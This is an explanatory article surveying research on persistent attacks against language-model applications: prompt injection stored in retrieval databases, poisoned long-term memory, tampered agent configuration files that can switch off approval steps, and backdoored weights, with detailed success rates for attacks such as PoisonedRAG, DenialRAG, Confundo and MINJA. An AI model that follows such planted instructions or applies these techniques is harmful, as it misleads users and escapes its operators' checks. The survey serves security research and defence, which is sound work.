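# Persistent compromise of language-model applications: poisoned retrieval databases, poisoned memory and the lasting effects of jailbreaks

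## What does it mean for an attacker to persist in a language-model application?

An attack persistently compromises a language-model application when its effects outlast the conversation in which it began. Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, produce text in response to text, and companies build them into chatbots, email assistants, coding tools and agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf. An attacker can often steer such an application by inserting instructions into the text its model reads. The influence normally ends when the user closes the chat, but it lasts if the attacker's text is stored somewhere the application will read it again, such as a document database, a saved note or a settings file.

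A deployed model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and answering a question doesn't change them. A chatbot can refer to something the user wrote five minutes ago only because the application sends the earlier conversation to the model with each new message. An attacker who wants to influence next week's answers therefore needs to change stored state that the application will read then.

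### How outside text reaches a model

The context window is the text a model can read when it produces an answer. It usually holds the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, and whatever the application has added from documents, websites or other software. A session is one conversation or task. Each new session, such as a new chat, starts with a fresh context window that contains only what the application puts there.

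Prompt injection is text that a model follows as an instruction even though it came from an untrusted source. The name dates from 2022 and echoes SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Direct injection comes from the person using the application. Indirect injection arrives in content that the model reads on the user's behalf, such as a web page or an email, and the user is the victim. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) explains that both work because language models cannot reliably distinguish trusted parties' instructions from data of unknown origin.

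A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something it was trained, or told by its developer, to refuse. It differs from injection, which only gets the attacker's instruction into the model's input, though one message can do both and people often use the terms interchangeably. If the instruction asks for something the model would do for any user, such as running a web search, the attacker may not need a jailbreak.

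Two common features give a model stored information in a session that would otherwise start blank. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, looks up passages in a database and places them in the context window before the model answers. A company's chatbot can use it to answer from the company's own manuals. Long-term memory consists of notes that an assistant saves about users or past tasks and reads in later sessions, such as ChatGPT's "memories" and Gemini's "saved information". An attacker can use either feature as the storage that the model lacks.

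### A reset that did not help

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration of the full cycle. They introduced the idea of indirect prompt injection and tested it on real products and on mock applications of their own. One mock application was a chat program built on OpenAI's GPT-4. To simulate long-term memory, they added a key-value store, a simple database that files each piece of text under a name.

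In the demonstration, the model read an injected prompt and followed its instruction to save part of the attack text in the store. The researchers then reset the application. The model behaved as it had before the attack, so a user would have had no reason to suspect anything. When the user asked it to read the last conversation from memory, the saved text returned to the context window and the model followed it again. The payload only gave the model a pirate accent, but Greshake and colleagues point out that a larger one could have been used.

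This demonstration used prepared data and showed only that the attack can work. The application could not reach any real system, and the team ran it at a sampling temperature of 0, which makes a model's output as repeatable as possible. They give a worked example but no success rate. The attack also depended on the user asking for the old conversation. Still, the example shows how an attack can persist through a reset, which empties the context window but does not clear the store.

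The same team noticed an even simpler route. Some ChatGPT plugins of the time could save the current conversation, including any documents the model had retrieved. An injection in one of those documents would go into memory too, without the attacker having to make the model save it.

In most of their other tests, the model kept following an injection until the conversation ended. This is weaker than persistence, because the injected text never has to outlast the context window.

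### Persistence as security engineers use the word

The term "persistence" is much older than language models. A malicious program that exists only in a computer's working memory disappears when the machine restarts, so to persist it might add itself to the list of programs that run at startup. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by an American non-profit, still uses the term this way in its 2026.07 release. It defines persistence as the techniques adversaries use to keep their access across restarts, changed credentials and other interruptions.

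For a language-model application, the interruption that matters most is the end of a session. An attacker persists if their influence outlasts the session in which it entered, without a new attack. Resetting a password does not remove that influence if it is stored in the user's saved memories. Unlike malware that runs by itself at startup, stored text does nothing until an application loads it and a model acts on it. Even then, it can use only the permissions the application already has.

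MITRE's general description of persistence gives poisoned training data and manipulated models as examples. MITRE added the entries that fit chatbots and agents later, in September 2025. They include AI Agent Context Poisoning, which has one variant for memory and another for chat threads, and a separate technique for modifying an agent's configuration. A third-party copy of the catalogue, insidejob's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, lists context poisoning under persistence and labels it "Demonstrated", meaning that it has worked in research or controlled environments.

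The thread variant is a borderline case. In a long-running shared Slack thread, one member's malicious message can change how an agent later answers the others. The attack persists if the agent starts each day with a fresh context window and reads the old messages back in, because the thread is then stored state. An attack within one unbroken conversation has not yet outlasted a session. MITRE also lists instructions that wait for a keyword or for the user's next message. Attackers use the delay to get past controls that block an agent's tools while untrusted text is present, but such an instruction persists only if it outlasts the session.

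OWASP, a non-profit known for its rankings of web-security risks, covers the subject in two lists. Its Top 10 for Agentic Applications ranks Memory and Context Poisoning sixth. *ASI06*, an online guide to that entry, explains that it is treated separately because analysts usually assume that each request is a fresh conversation, which is not true once an agent has memory. OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications ranks Data and Model Poisoning fourth. Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting from Injection to Interaction*, match that entry to persistent data manipulation, one of the traditional web vulnerabilities in their comparison. A developer who wants to know where an attacker could persist therefore has to consult both lists and check more than one part of the application.

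### Where the attacker's text can stay

The retrieval corpus, the documents that an application searches, is often the easiest place for an attacker to reach. Anyone who can send an email, file a support ticket, edit a shared document or publish a web page may be able to add text to it. MITRE lists email, OneDrive, Google Drive and the ticketing system Jira as ways in. It also lists images, because many systems extract searchable text from screenshots and invoices. The application reads a planted document only when a query retrieves it, but if a whole organisation shares the corpus, any employee can make that query, and several AI tools may use the same documents.

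Code-completion tools choose the model's context by gathering snippets from recently opened files and related code, so the lookup need not be a conventional search. When Greshake and colleagues put an injection into a comment in a software package, it stayed active until the tool dropped that text from the context. Its success depended heavily on what surrounded it, and it worked much less well inside larger programs.

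The assistant itself normally writes the notes in its long-term memory. When a user says "remember that I prefer short answers", the model calls a tool that saves a line to that user's database. Because ordinary language can trigger this tool, anyone whose text the model reads may be able to trigger it too. Depending on the product, the application reads the notes at the start of every session or only when they seem relevant. A poisoned memory usually harms only one user, since memories belong to an account. Greshake and colleagues warned of an exception in which several applications share a memory, so an injection that enters through one can affect another.

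Instruction and configuration files set which standing instructions an agent follows, which tools and knowledge sources it uses, and when it asks a human for approval. Users and developers write these files, and an agent with permission to edit files on the machine can write them too. The agent typically reads them when it starts. MITRE notes that a malicious change outlasts any single agent and affects every agent that shares the configuration. Such a change can also switch off the approval step that would have stopped the next attack.

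Many agents accept add-on packages, often called skills, that contain instructions. The threat model for one such agent, OpenClaw, lists malicious skills, poisoned skill updates and tampering with the agent's configuration as persistence threats. Updates are useful to attackers because people tend to examine a package when they first install it and rarely afterwards.

The weights are the hardest of these places to write to and the most certain to affect later sessions. An attacker has to get material into the training data or publish an altered model that others download. The influence is then present in every call, whatever the context window contains, although it may show only when a particular trigger appears (a backdoor). Everyone who uses an application built on the model is exposed. The weights also contain no suspicious sentence that an operator could find and delete. Poisoned weights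 and poisoned documents need separate fixes, because emptying every database leaves the weights unchanged and replacing the model leaves the documents in place.

An application is generally least likely to read the places where strangers can write. Shared configuration files and poorly guarded memories are exceptions, which is part of their appeal to an attacker.

### Persistence as one stage of a longer attack

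Brodt and colleagues fit persistence into a kill chain, a way of dividing an intrusion into steps that the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin published for conventional attacks in 2011. They call malicious prompts of this kind promptware, and their version has seven stages:

1. Initial access: the attacker gets an instruction into the context window, by prompt injection.
2. Privilege escalation: a jailbreak overcomes the model's refusals.
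3. Reconnaissance: the injected prompt has the model report what files, tools and data the application can reach.
4. Persistence: the instruction goes into a memory or a retrieval source.
5. Command and control: the application repeatedly fetches fresh orders from the attacker.
6. Lateral movement: the attack spreads to other agents, users or devices.
7. Actions on objective: the harm itself, such as stealing data or transferring money.

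Attackers may skip, merge or reorder these stages, and none of the thirty-six attacks in the paper's table includes all seven. Most of the stages do not require persistence, but command and control does, according to Brodt and colleagues, because an attacker cannot keep sending orders to an application they no longer control. A stored instruction is more dangerous when it tells the application to collect new instructions, because the attacker can then change the attack's purpose from day to day instead of being limited to what they thought of when they wrote it.

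Remote control may not always need persistence in the strict sense. Greshake and colleagues had an already compromised model fetch new commands from a mock attacker's server, and such a loop could run within a single conversation. Brodt and colleagues label such a case "session-scoped" persistence in their table, but this is hard to reconcile with their own definition of persistence as keeping a foothold across different sessions.

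They also write that no incident from 2023 demonstrated persistence, but researchers had shown it in a laboratory by then. They list the paper by Greshake and colleagues among that year's incidents, but the entry concerns Bing Chat and plugins, so they may not have counted the mock application with the key-value store.

### Is reactivation ever guaranteed?

Brodt and colleagues divide persistence into two kinds. In retrieval-dependent persistence, the stored text acts only when a later query brings it into the context window. In retrieval-independent persistence, the application loads the text into every session whatever the query, so they argue that its return is guaranteed rather than a matter of probability. Their examples of this second kind are the memory features of ChatGPT and Gemini.

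The guarantee holds only for memory features that load all their notes every time, and many do not. Christian Schneider's article *Memory poisoning in AI agents* describes a memory system that fetches the entries relevant to the current task, including the poisoned one. Greshake and colleagues had earlier cited simulated agents that stored a stream of observations and recalled the relevant ones. In their own demonstration, the attack text was in what they called long-term memory, but it returned only because the user asked for the last conversation. This is retrieval-dependent persistence by Brodt and colleagues' definitions, even though they treat that kind of store as retrieval-independent.

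Loading the text is not the end of the matter either, since the model may ignore it or refuse. For a single planting attempt and one later session, the chance of success is a product:

P(success) = P(stored) × P(loaded, if stored) × P(acted on, if loaded)

Retrieval-independent persistence raises the middle term to 1 and leaves the other two unchanged. Brodt and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of initial access that an instruction in the context window does not by itself ensure a successful attack.

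Even a poisoned document that is rarely retrieved can become likely to reach the context window over many sessions. If its chance of appearing in any given session is *p*, and sessions are independent, the chance that it appears at least once in *n* sessions is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With an invented value of 5 per cent for *p*, that chance is about 92 per cent after fifty sessions. Real users return to the same topics, so their sessions are not independent and the true figure for one person could be far from this. But when hundreds of people search the same corpus, the number of sessions grows quickly, and a poisoned document that answers a common question may do more harm than a poisoned note in one person's memory.

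The two kinds therefore differ in degree, and the useful measure is how often the application loads the text. The distinction still matters to the attacker, who has to guess what people will ask if the planted document must be retrieved, but not if the text is loaded into every session.

### The unread email

Brodt and colleagues count emails and calendar invitations as retrieval-dependent persistence. But if an attacker has sent a message with hidden instructions and the victim's assistant has not read it yet, it is not obvious that anything has persisted.

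Persistence presupposes a foothold that the attacker can keep, and a malicious message gives the attacker no influence over the application until the application first reads it. In ordinary security, a malicious attachment that nobody has opened is likewise a delivery that has not yet succeeded. There is still a case for calling the unread message persistent, because it can wait in the mailbox for months and take effect without any further attack. MITRE also says that prompts planted through email or ticketing systems may persist on a victim's system for an extended period.

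It seems better to call an attack persistent only once it affects a second session. An assistant that summarises each new email once and never rereads it gives the attacker one chance, however long the message has been waiting. If the assistant instead searches the whole mailbox for every question, it may load the message in March and again in June. The attacker's influence has then outlasted the session in which it entered, without further action by the attacker.

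How common persistence appears to be depends on how it is defined. A strict count would require evidence that the planted text worked in a later session, not just that it was present in a mailbox or shared folder. Of the seventeen incidents that Brodt and colleagues mark as persistent, nine are retrieval-dependent.

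## How does poisoned text enter a retrieval database and change the answers?

Poisoned text enters a retrieval database the same way any other document does. Someone writes it somewhere the application collects material from, and the application copies it in. It changes an answer only if a search retrieves it and the model follows it.

### From document to answer

A RAG system works in two phases, which *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls document ingestion and serving. Ingestion starts when a crawler fetches web pages or the application copies files from a shared drive. The application then cuts each document into chunks so it can later fetch one relevant passage instead of the whole document. Developers tune the maximum chunk length. Hu and colleagues settled on 128 tokens, roughly a hundred English words (a token is a word or a piece of one).

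Next, the application indexes each chunk. An embedding model turns the chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. Keyword methods such as BM25 instead score a chunk by how often the query's words occur in it. Some systems use both.

When a user asks a question, the application embeds the question too and compares it with the stored chunks. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

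sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|),

where q and d are the vectors of the question and the chunk. It is close to 1 when the vectors point the same way. The application keeps the *k* highest-scoring chunks, with *k* often between three and ten. It may pass them through a reranker, a second model that judges their relevance to the question again and changes their order. Finally, it puts the chunks and the question into the context window, and the model writes an answer.

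All of these steps select for relevance. The basic pipeline has no step that checks whether a chunk is true or who wrote it.

### Who can add text, and where

Outsiders can reach only the source documents, such as web pages, emails and support tickets. Contributors, such as an employee who edits the internal wiki or a supplier whose data the company imports, write to a collection that readers already trust. An insider who runs the pipeline can put finished chunks straight into the index, avoiding both any review of incoming documents and the splitting that can ruin an outsider's text.

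Most experiments assume that the attacker has already placed text in the database. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, assumes that the attacker has edited a wiki page, uploaded a file to a shared repository or compromised an upstream data source. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, object that such access is often unrealistic for private or curated collections. Published success rates therefore usually measure only what happens after the text is stored, and the end-to-end rate would be lower.

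### Two conditions

To change an answer, a poisoned text must be returned by the search for the target question and, once in the context window, lead the model to give the attacker's answer. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known attack of this kind, which uses a separate part of each poisoned text to meet each condition. One part resembles the question, so that the search ranks the text highly, and the other states the wrong answer as fact.

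One of Korn's experiments measured each condition separately. He had a model write ordinary passages that gave a wrong answer, with nothing added to help the search find them. A standard system, which searches once and then answers, retrieved these passages for about 61.5 per cent of the questions. When it retrieved one, it gave the wrong answer 52.1 per cent of the time. These rates multiply to 32 per cent, close to the 32.8 per cent that Korn measured over all questions. An attacker can raise either rate, and the later attacks raise both.

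### One inserted text or five

Suppose a company's assistant retrieves five passages for each question, and a new employee asks how many days of annual leave they get. The handbook lists 25, and an attacker wants the assistant to answer 15. The similarity scores below are invented.

| Rank | Clean database | One text inserted | Five texts inserted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | genuine, 0.82 | planted, 0.88 | planted, 0.88 |
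| 2 | genuine, 0.79 | genuine, 0.82 | planted, 0.87 |
| 3 | genuine, 0.76 | genuine, 0.79 | planted, 0.86 |
| 4 | genuine, 0.73 | genuine, 0.76 | planted, 0.85 |
| 5 | genuine, 0.71 | genuine, 0.73 | planted, 0.84 |

A planted text must score above 0.71 to be retrieved. One such text displaces the weakest genuine passage and leaves four others, so the model has to resolve a contradiction. Five planted texts displace every genuine passage, which leaves no contradiction. The model can then answer 15, decline to answer, or fall back on its training, which is unlikely to include this company's leave policy.

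Five poisoned texts do not always take all of the top five results. If they scored 0.88, 0.83, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, only the first three would make the top five, alongside the genuine passages at 0.82 and 0.79.

The size of the database does not affect this calculation. A million more documents about other subjects would change nothing, since they would all score below 0.71. More genuine passages about annual leave would help only if they scored high enough to be retrieved.

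### PoisonedRAG

Zou and colleagues first posted *PoisonedRAG* in February 2024 and presented the peer-reviewed version at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. One of their tests used Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions that researchers pair with passages from Wikipedia, with a database of 2,681,468 clean texts. *PoisonedRAG* reports that five poisoned texts per target question produced the attacker's answer for 97 per cent of the target questions in a black-box setting, where the attacker cannot inspect the system's internals. Five earlier methods each succeeded on less than 70 per cent.

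Five texts among 2.7 million is about two in a million, which is why the result often seems striking. But Korn points out that the system retrieved five passages per question, so the poisoned texts could fill every place, as in the right-hand column of the table. He thinks such a test shows whether a model will follow the attacker's text but reveals little about whether it can reason about conflicting evidence. A later team reran PoisonedRAG with a single text on eight models, and the attack succeeded on between 33 and 68 per cent of Natural Questions items. These models were different from those in the original test, so the smaller number of texts may not explain the whole drop.

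### A single document

Planting one document is easier than planting five, and later attackers found better ways to word a single document. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) introduced CorruptRAG, which uses one text per question to present the correct answer as out of date. According to Korn, its two versions originally succeeded on 95 and 97 per cent of Natural Questions items. AuthChain, from *One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025), supports the wrong answer with invented experts or institutions.

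Both attacks avoid directly refuting the correct answer, since naming it might prompt the model to use what it learned in training. *DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) instead uses a passage of at most 100 words that names the correct answer and gives a made-up reason for thinking earlier sources were wrong. In one example, about the number of episodes in a television season, the passage claims that sources giving the true figure mistakenly counted a two-part finale as one episode.

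The study compared five single-document attacks on eight models, using 100 questions from each of three question sets. It included only questions that the unpoisoned system answered correctly, and the system retrieved five passages for each question. The table gives the average success rates.

| Attack | How the passage makes its case | Four cheaper models | Four "frontier" models |
|---|---|---|---|
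| DenialRAG | names and denies the correct answer | 83.5% | about 53% |
| PIA-direct | pushes the wrong answer bluntly, like an instruction | 77.8% | 57.8% |
| CorruptRAG | calls the correct answer outdated | 76.5% | about 65% |
| AuthChain | cites invented authorities | 73.9% | 49.3% |
| PoisonedRAG, one text | states the wrong answer | 54.7% | about 43% |

All five attacks did worse on the second group, which runs from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to GPT-5.5. Within that group, newer models were not always safer. DenialRAG's average success rate was 52 per cent on GPT-4o, 69 per cent on GPT-5.2 and 40 per cent on GPT-5.5. The most effective attack also varied by model. PIA-direct succeeded on 91 to 99 per cent of questions with GPT-5.2, depending on the question set. With GPT-5.5, CorruptRAG was the most effective, at 69 to 91 per cent, compared with 31 to 44 per cent for DenialRAG. A company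 that tested GPT-5.5 only with DenialRAG would greatly underestimate the model's vulnerability.

Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a stronger model can check a flat denial against what it learned in training. A claim that the facts have since changed is harder to check, because the change may have happened after the model was trained. This would matter more for a private database, where the model learned nothing in training that it could compare with the planted text. All three question sets cover public facts, so they may understate that risk.

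The denial contributes most to DenialRAG's success. Removing it and leaving only the wrong answer with its supporting details lowered the success rate by 17 percentage points on average across four models. Adding clean passages did not stop the attack in tests on two small models. With one poisoned passage guaranteed a place among up to twenty, DenialRAG still succeeded on 83 to 93 per cent of Natural Questions items.

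One weakness of the study by Zhurekbay and colleagues is that it counts an attack as successful if the wrong answer appears anywhere in the response, so a model that mentions the false claim in order to reject it still counts as fooled. Korn's measure excludes such responses. Both studies tested CorruptRAG on GPT-5-mini with Natural Questions. The success rate was 83 per cent for Zhurekbay and colleagues and 82 per cent for Korn, who retrieved ten passages instead of five. In that case, at least, the looser count does not seem to have inflated the figure much.

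### Cut-up documents and reworded questions

These figures may still overstate the danger, because they come from tests in which the poisoned passage enters the database whole and the user asks exactly the question that the attacker prepared for. Hu and colleagues argue that real systems give the attacker neither advantage. Chunking can split a poisoned text so that one chunk resembles the question and another holds the wrong answer, and people word the same question in many ways.

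They tested this by hiding poisoned texts in longer documents, splitting those into chunks of 128 tokens and retrieving the top three. On questions about the Harry Potter books, with the small model Llama3-8b generating the answers, AuthChain was the most successful earlier attack, with a success rate of 54 per cent. Zhurekbay and colleagues had measured 75 to 83 per cent for AuthChain with a similar model and intact passages, but they used different question sets, so the whole gap can't be attributed to chunking. Rewording the questions then reduced the earlier attacks' success rates by a further 40 to 50 per cent.

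The same team then built an attack for these conditions. They trained a small language model to write poisoned texts, rewarding drafts that worked in a simulated RAG system. A draft scored well if several embedding models ranked it highly and a stand-in model gave the attacker's desired answer, including when the question was reworded. To prepare for chunking, they cut each draft at a random point and scored the better half. The model learned to write texts in which either half could carry out the attack alone.

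The resulting attack, Confundo, had a success rate of 88 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for AuthChain, and rewording the questions reduced its success by only 7 per cent. Its texts averaged about 31 words, while AuthChain's averaged 115. It also worked on components it had not trained against, succeeding 86 to 92 per cent of the time across a range of answering models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adding a reranker lowered the success rate only to 78 per cent, probably because rerankers score texts by their relevance to the question and the attacker has written the text to be relevant.

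Confundo can also change the tone of an answer. On controversial questions, one system gave negative responses 6 per cent of the time without poisoning and 60 per cent of the time with Confundo. Two attacks designed to change tone reached at most 10 per cent.

The objection about clean pipelines therefore holds for the older attacks, whose published rates are a poor guide to how they would perform against a working product. The objection is weaker against an attacker who plans for chunking. The comparison comes from the team that built the winning attack, so an independent repeat would make the attack's margin more convincing.

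### Systems that search more than once

Korn asked how much depends on what the application does with the passages it retrieves. He kept the model (GPT-5-mini) and the database (2.68 million Wikipedia passages) the same and compared four designs:

- The standard design retrieves ten passages and answers in one step.
- In the agentic design, the model can search again and open individual documents before it answers.
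- The debate design gives each of ten passages to a separate copy of the model. The copies compare answers over several rounds, and a final step sums up.
- The recursive design collects every passage from the articles that a broad search turns up, typically about 2,600 passages. The model then writes code to sort through and compare them.

He planted one document for each of 921 questions. Before he did so, the top ten passages for every question included correct evidence. The attack columns below count only questions that a design answered correctly without poisoning, and the "plain contradiction" column is further limited to questions for which the design retrieved the planted passage.

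| Design | Correct answers, no attack | Fooled by a plain contradiction | Fooled by CorruptRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Debate | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Agentic | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Recursive | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

Letting the model search again nearly halved CorruptRAG's success rate without reducing accuracy. The debate design appears to perform similarly under attack but is much less useful, because it gave no definite answer to 41 per cent of questions even without an attack. Korn warns that his version of the debate design differs from the original and may not represent it fairly.

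The recursive design did best, but it also had far more clean text to work with. Its advantage could come from how it compares passages or just from having 2,600 of them, and Korn's experiment cannot separate these explanations. DenialRAG succeeded among twenty passages, which suggests that a little extra text does not help much, but this may not hold for 2,600.

Users of the standard design would seldom have known that anything was wrong. Under CorruptRAG, at most 7.5 per cent of its answers were correct and also pointed out the contradiction. The true share is probably about half that, because the model Korn used to classify the answers labelled them as containing such warnings roughly twice as often as people did.

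### Keyword search and the subject of the database

The search method is another thing a developer can change. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, tested hybrid search, which combines vector similarity *v* with a BM25 keyword score *b*, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

score = α*v* + (1 − α)*b*

If α is 0.5, a planted text that scores 1.0 on similarity but 0.2 on keywords gets a combined score of 0.6. A genuine passage that scores 0.8 on similarity and 0.9 on keywords gets 0.85 and ranks above it.

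Thornton's attack needs two planted documents. One is mostly innocent and links ordinary topics to the attacker's subject, and the other carries the harmful instructions. An optimiser swaps words in both documents to bring their vectors closer to that of the target question. An attack counts as an overall success only if the search returns both documents for the target question and returns them for fewer than 30 per cent of harmless questions, so that they stay hidden.

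In a test on 67,941 posts from Security Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, vector search returned both documents in 19 of 50 attacks (38 per cent), but only three attacks (6 per cent) also stayed hidden. Hybrid search did not return both documents in any of the 50 attacks. Thornton then optimised new documents for keywords as well as similarity, and hybrid search returned both in all 25 attempts. Between 20 and 44 per cent of these attacks succeeded overall, depending on α.

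Thornton compares that 20 to 44 per cent with the original 38 per cent and concludes that hybrid search makes attacks considerably harder, but the 38 per cent counts only retrieval, while the 20 to 44 per cent counts attacks that were both retrieved and stayed hidden. On matching measures, retrieval rose from 38 to 100 per cent, and overall success rose from 6 per cent to between 20 and 44 per cent. The adapted attack therefore did better against hybrid search than the original did against vector search, although it had less competition because the test used a sample of only 2,000 documents.

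Hybrid search clearly stops attacks that ignore keywords, but many attacks include the right keywords. CorruptRAG and DenialRAG both start the planted text with the target question, which should score well on keywords too. Hu and colleagues found that keyword search and a hybrid search engine retrieved Confundo's texts almost every time.

Thornton also compared subjects by planting the same kind of security-related text among Wikipedia articles. The search returned both planted documents for the target question every time, but none of the 25 attempts counted as a success, only because the documents also turned up for nearly all of the harmless questions. This happened because security terms are rare in an encyclopedia. Turning up so often would make the documents easier to notice, but someone who asked the target question would still have received them.

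In a smaller test on 156,777 documents from a network-security company, three attacks prepared for other databases failed. Three more, prepared with the embedding model the system used, all ranked first or second. Six attacks are too few to give a rate, but the results suggest that knowing which embedding model a target uses helps an attacker a lot.

The choice of model also mattered. With the poisoned documents already in the context window, 7 of 15 attacks succeeded on GPT-5.3 and 14 of 15 on Llama 4. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, 9 of 15 attacks counted as successful, but a separate model judged only one of the answers to be a safety violation. Claude often acknowledged the planted material without giving usable instructions, so part of the difference between models depends on how success is defined.

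### When the database is the web

Deep-research agents take a question, run many web searches and write a report with citations. They retrieve text from a search engine's index rather than a closed collection of documents, so anyone can add text without breaking in, for example by commenting on a forum thread. But attackers can't predict exactly what the agent will search for, because it writes its own queries.

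Zhang and colleagues, at Cornell Tech, found that this protects the agents less than one might expect, because different searches on a topic keep returning the same pages. They ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Sites where users write the content, chiefly Reddit, supplied 17 to 23 per cent of the pages retrieved. They also calculated each page's recurrence, the share of questions on a topic for which the agent retrieves it. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for all eleven of its product-comparison questions. A comment on such a page could affect many people's sessions.

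The team added the text using software that sat between the search engine and the agent, so they posted nothing to the live web. The software changed a result only when the search returned the chosen page. The added text was about 13 words long and recommended something that does not exist, such as an invented Mexican restaurant in Austin.

With one altered page per topic, the search returned that page in 57 to 76 per cent of runs, depending on the agent. In those runs, 38 to 51 per cent of the reports mentioned the invented name. Across all runs, 22 to 37 per cent did. With three altered pages, the rate rose to 42–62 per cent of the runs in which the search returned at least one of them. The detailed results show that the 38 to 51 per cent is the share of reports that mention the name in runs where the search returned the page, but the paper's abstract describes it as the share that cite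 the attacker's content.

In this test, the agents saw only the snippet of about 25 words that a search engine shows under each result, so the added text made up about a third of what they read from that page. On the real web, the search engine chooses the snippet and may leave out a new comment. The researchers therefore also gave the agents whole Reddit threads with about 130 words added at the end. The planted text was then at most 4 per cent of everything the agent retrieved. In runs where the thread appeared, 30 to 53 per cent of reports still mentioned the invented name, which is 18 to 31 per cent of all runs.

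How often the agents mentioned an invented name depended heavily on the subject. When the question was about alternatives to a roadside-assistance company, one agent mentioned the invented company in 67 per cent of the runs that returned the page, and another did so in 100 per cent. No agent mentioned an invented cryptocurrency more than 30 per cent of the time. In a further test, on 460 questions about medical supplements, the altered result came up 99 times and led Co-STORM to mention a non-existent compound 46 times, or in 10 per cent of all runs.

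All three agents used GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, to write their reports. The DenialRAG results vary a lot between models, so the rates for a current product could be quite different. The team also did not measure how long a planted comment would escape removal by moderators and stay in a search index.

The researchers counted the sources that two commercial agents cited for the same 176 questions, but did not attack the agents because that would have meant publishing false content. User-written pages made up 12.1 per cent of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research and 0.4 per cent (3 of 748) of those from OpenAI's Deep Research. OpenAI's system may be much less exposed to this attack, or it may read such pages without citing them.

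## How can an attacker plant something in an assistant's long-term memory?

Long-term memory contains only what the assistant, or a program running alongside it, has saved, so an attacker usually has to get the assistant to save the planted note.

### What makes an assistant save something

Users can ask an assistant to remember a fact, but many agents also save notes unprompted. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, describe four ways in which an agent comes to write to its memory:

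- Explicit saving: some text in the context window tells the agent to remember something, and it does.
- Automatic extraction: the system prompt contains a standing policy, such as saving anything relevant or important, and the model applies it to whatever it reads.
- Summaries: when a conversation grows too long or ends, the agent condenses it and keeps the summary.
- Records of past tasks: after finishing a job, the agent writes up the steps as a reusable procedure, or skill.

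An attacker needs to supply an instruction only when the agent saves memories explicitly. With other methods, the attacker can write text that looks worth keeping and rely on the agent's own rules to save it. Similarly, in *MemoryDojo* (2026), a benchmark for memory poisoning, the application updates its memory at the end of each session, so poisoned text in a tool's output can enter memory with everything else.

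Applications also differ in which program saves the notes. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) compares two designs. In ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the model that answers the user also saves the notes, by calling a memory tool. Other applications have a separate memory manager, such as Mem0, which reads the conversation and selects what to keep.

### Three steps, multiplied

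The three steps that any stored attack must pass (saved, retrieved and acted on) apply to memory too, and an invented example shows how quickly they reduce the chance of success. Suppose an attacker gets the same document in front of 1,000 users, and the assistant saves the planted note with a probability of 0.9. That leaves 900 users with a poisoned memory. If a later session retrieves the note with a probability of 0.3, it reaches the context window for 270 of them. If the model then acts on it with a probability of 0.6, the attack works on 162:

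0.9 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.162, or about 16 per cent.

This attack's success rate is 90, 60 or 16 per cent, depending on what is counted. The end-to-end rate would be 54 per cent if the assistant loaded all its notes into every session.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, measured all three steps in one experiment. They built an agent with a memory, a file system and tools for shopping, travel or finance, and ran 486 cases on each of five models. After the agent had received the attacker's request, they ended the session, deleted the conversation and started a new session with an innocent request. On average, the agent saved the planted text in 77.4 per cent of attempts. A later session loaded 86.3 per cent of the saved texts, and the model acted on 64.6 per cent of those. The end-to-end rate was 41.9 per cent. (The three averages multiply to 43 per cent,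 because an average of products isn't the product of the averages.)

In the shopping tests, GLM-5.1 and Llama-3.1-8B had similar end-to-end rates, 35 and 28 per cent, but failed at different steps. GLM-5.1 saved the planted text 37 per cent of the time but acted on it in every session that loaded it. Llama-3.1-8B saved it 96 per cent of the time and acted on it in 40 per cent of the sessions that loaded it. A developer using GLM-5.1 gets some protection from the model's refusals to save the text, but has none once the text is saved.

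Whether the text came back also depended on where the agent stored it. Text in a store that the application loads automatically came back every time, while text that the agent had to look up came back about half the time. Most of the failures happened because the agent never searched.

### How much access the attacker needs

*AgentPoison* (2024) describes the earliest of the main attacks, which also assumes the attacker has the most access. An algorithm looks for a trigger phrase that gives any query containing it a distinctive vector, so that the search returns the attacker's poisoned records. The paper tests the attack on three agents. The attacker has to insert the records directly into the store and get the trigger into a later query. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) object in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* that real attackers often can't do either.

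The MINJA attack uses only ordinary questions. *MemoryGraft* (Srivastava and He, December 2025) describes an attack that enters through a document the agent reads. Pulipaka and colleagues also use a document, but they use it to plant a false fact about the user.

| Attack | What the attacker must be able to do | What enters the memory | Who is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | write to the store and get a trigger into a later query | records linked to the trigger | anyone whose query contains the trigger |
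| MINJA | ask questions of an agent whose users share one memory | records that confuse one person or product with another | other users who ask about that person or product |
| MemoryGraft | supply a document containing code that the agent runs | false records of successful work | later users of the same store |
| Sleeper memory poisoning | supply a document, web page or email that the assistant reads | a false fact about the user | that user |

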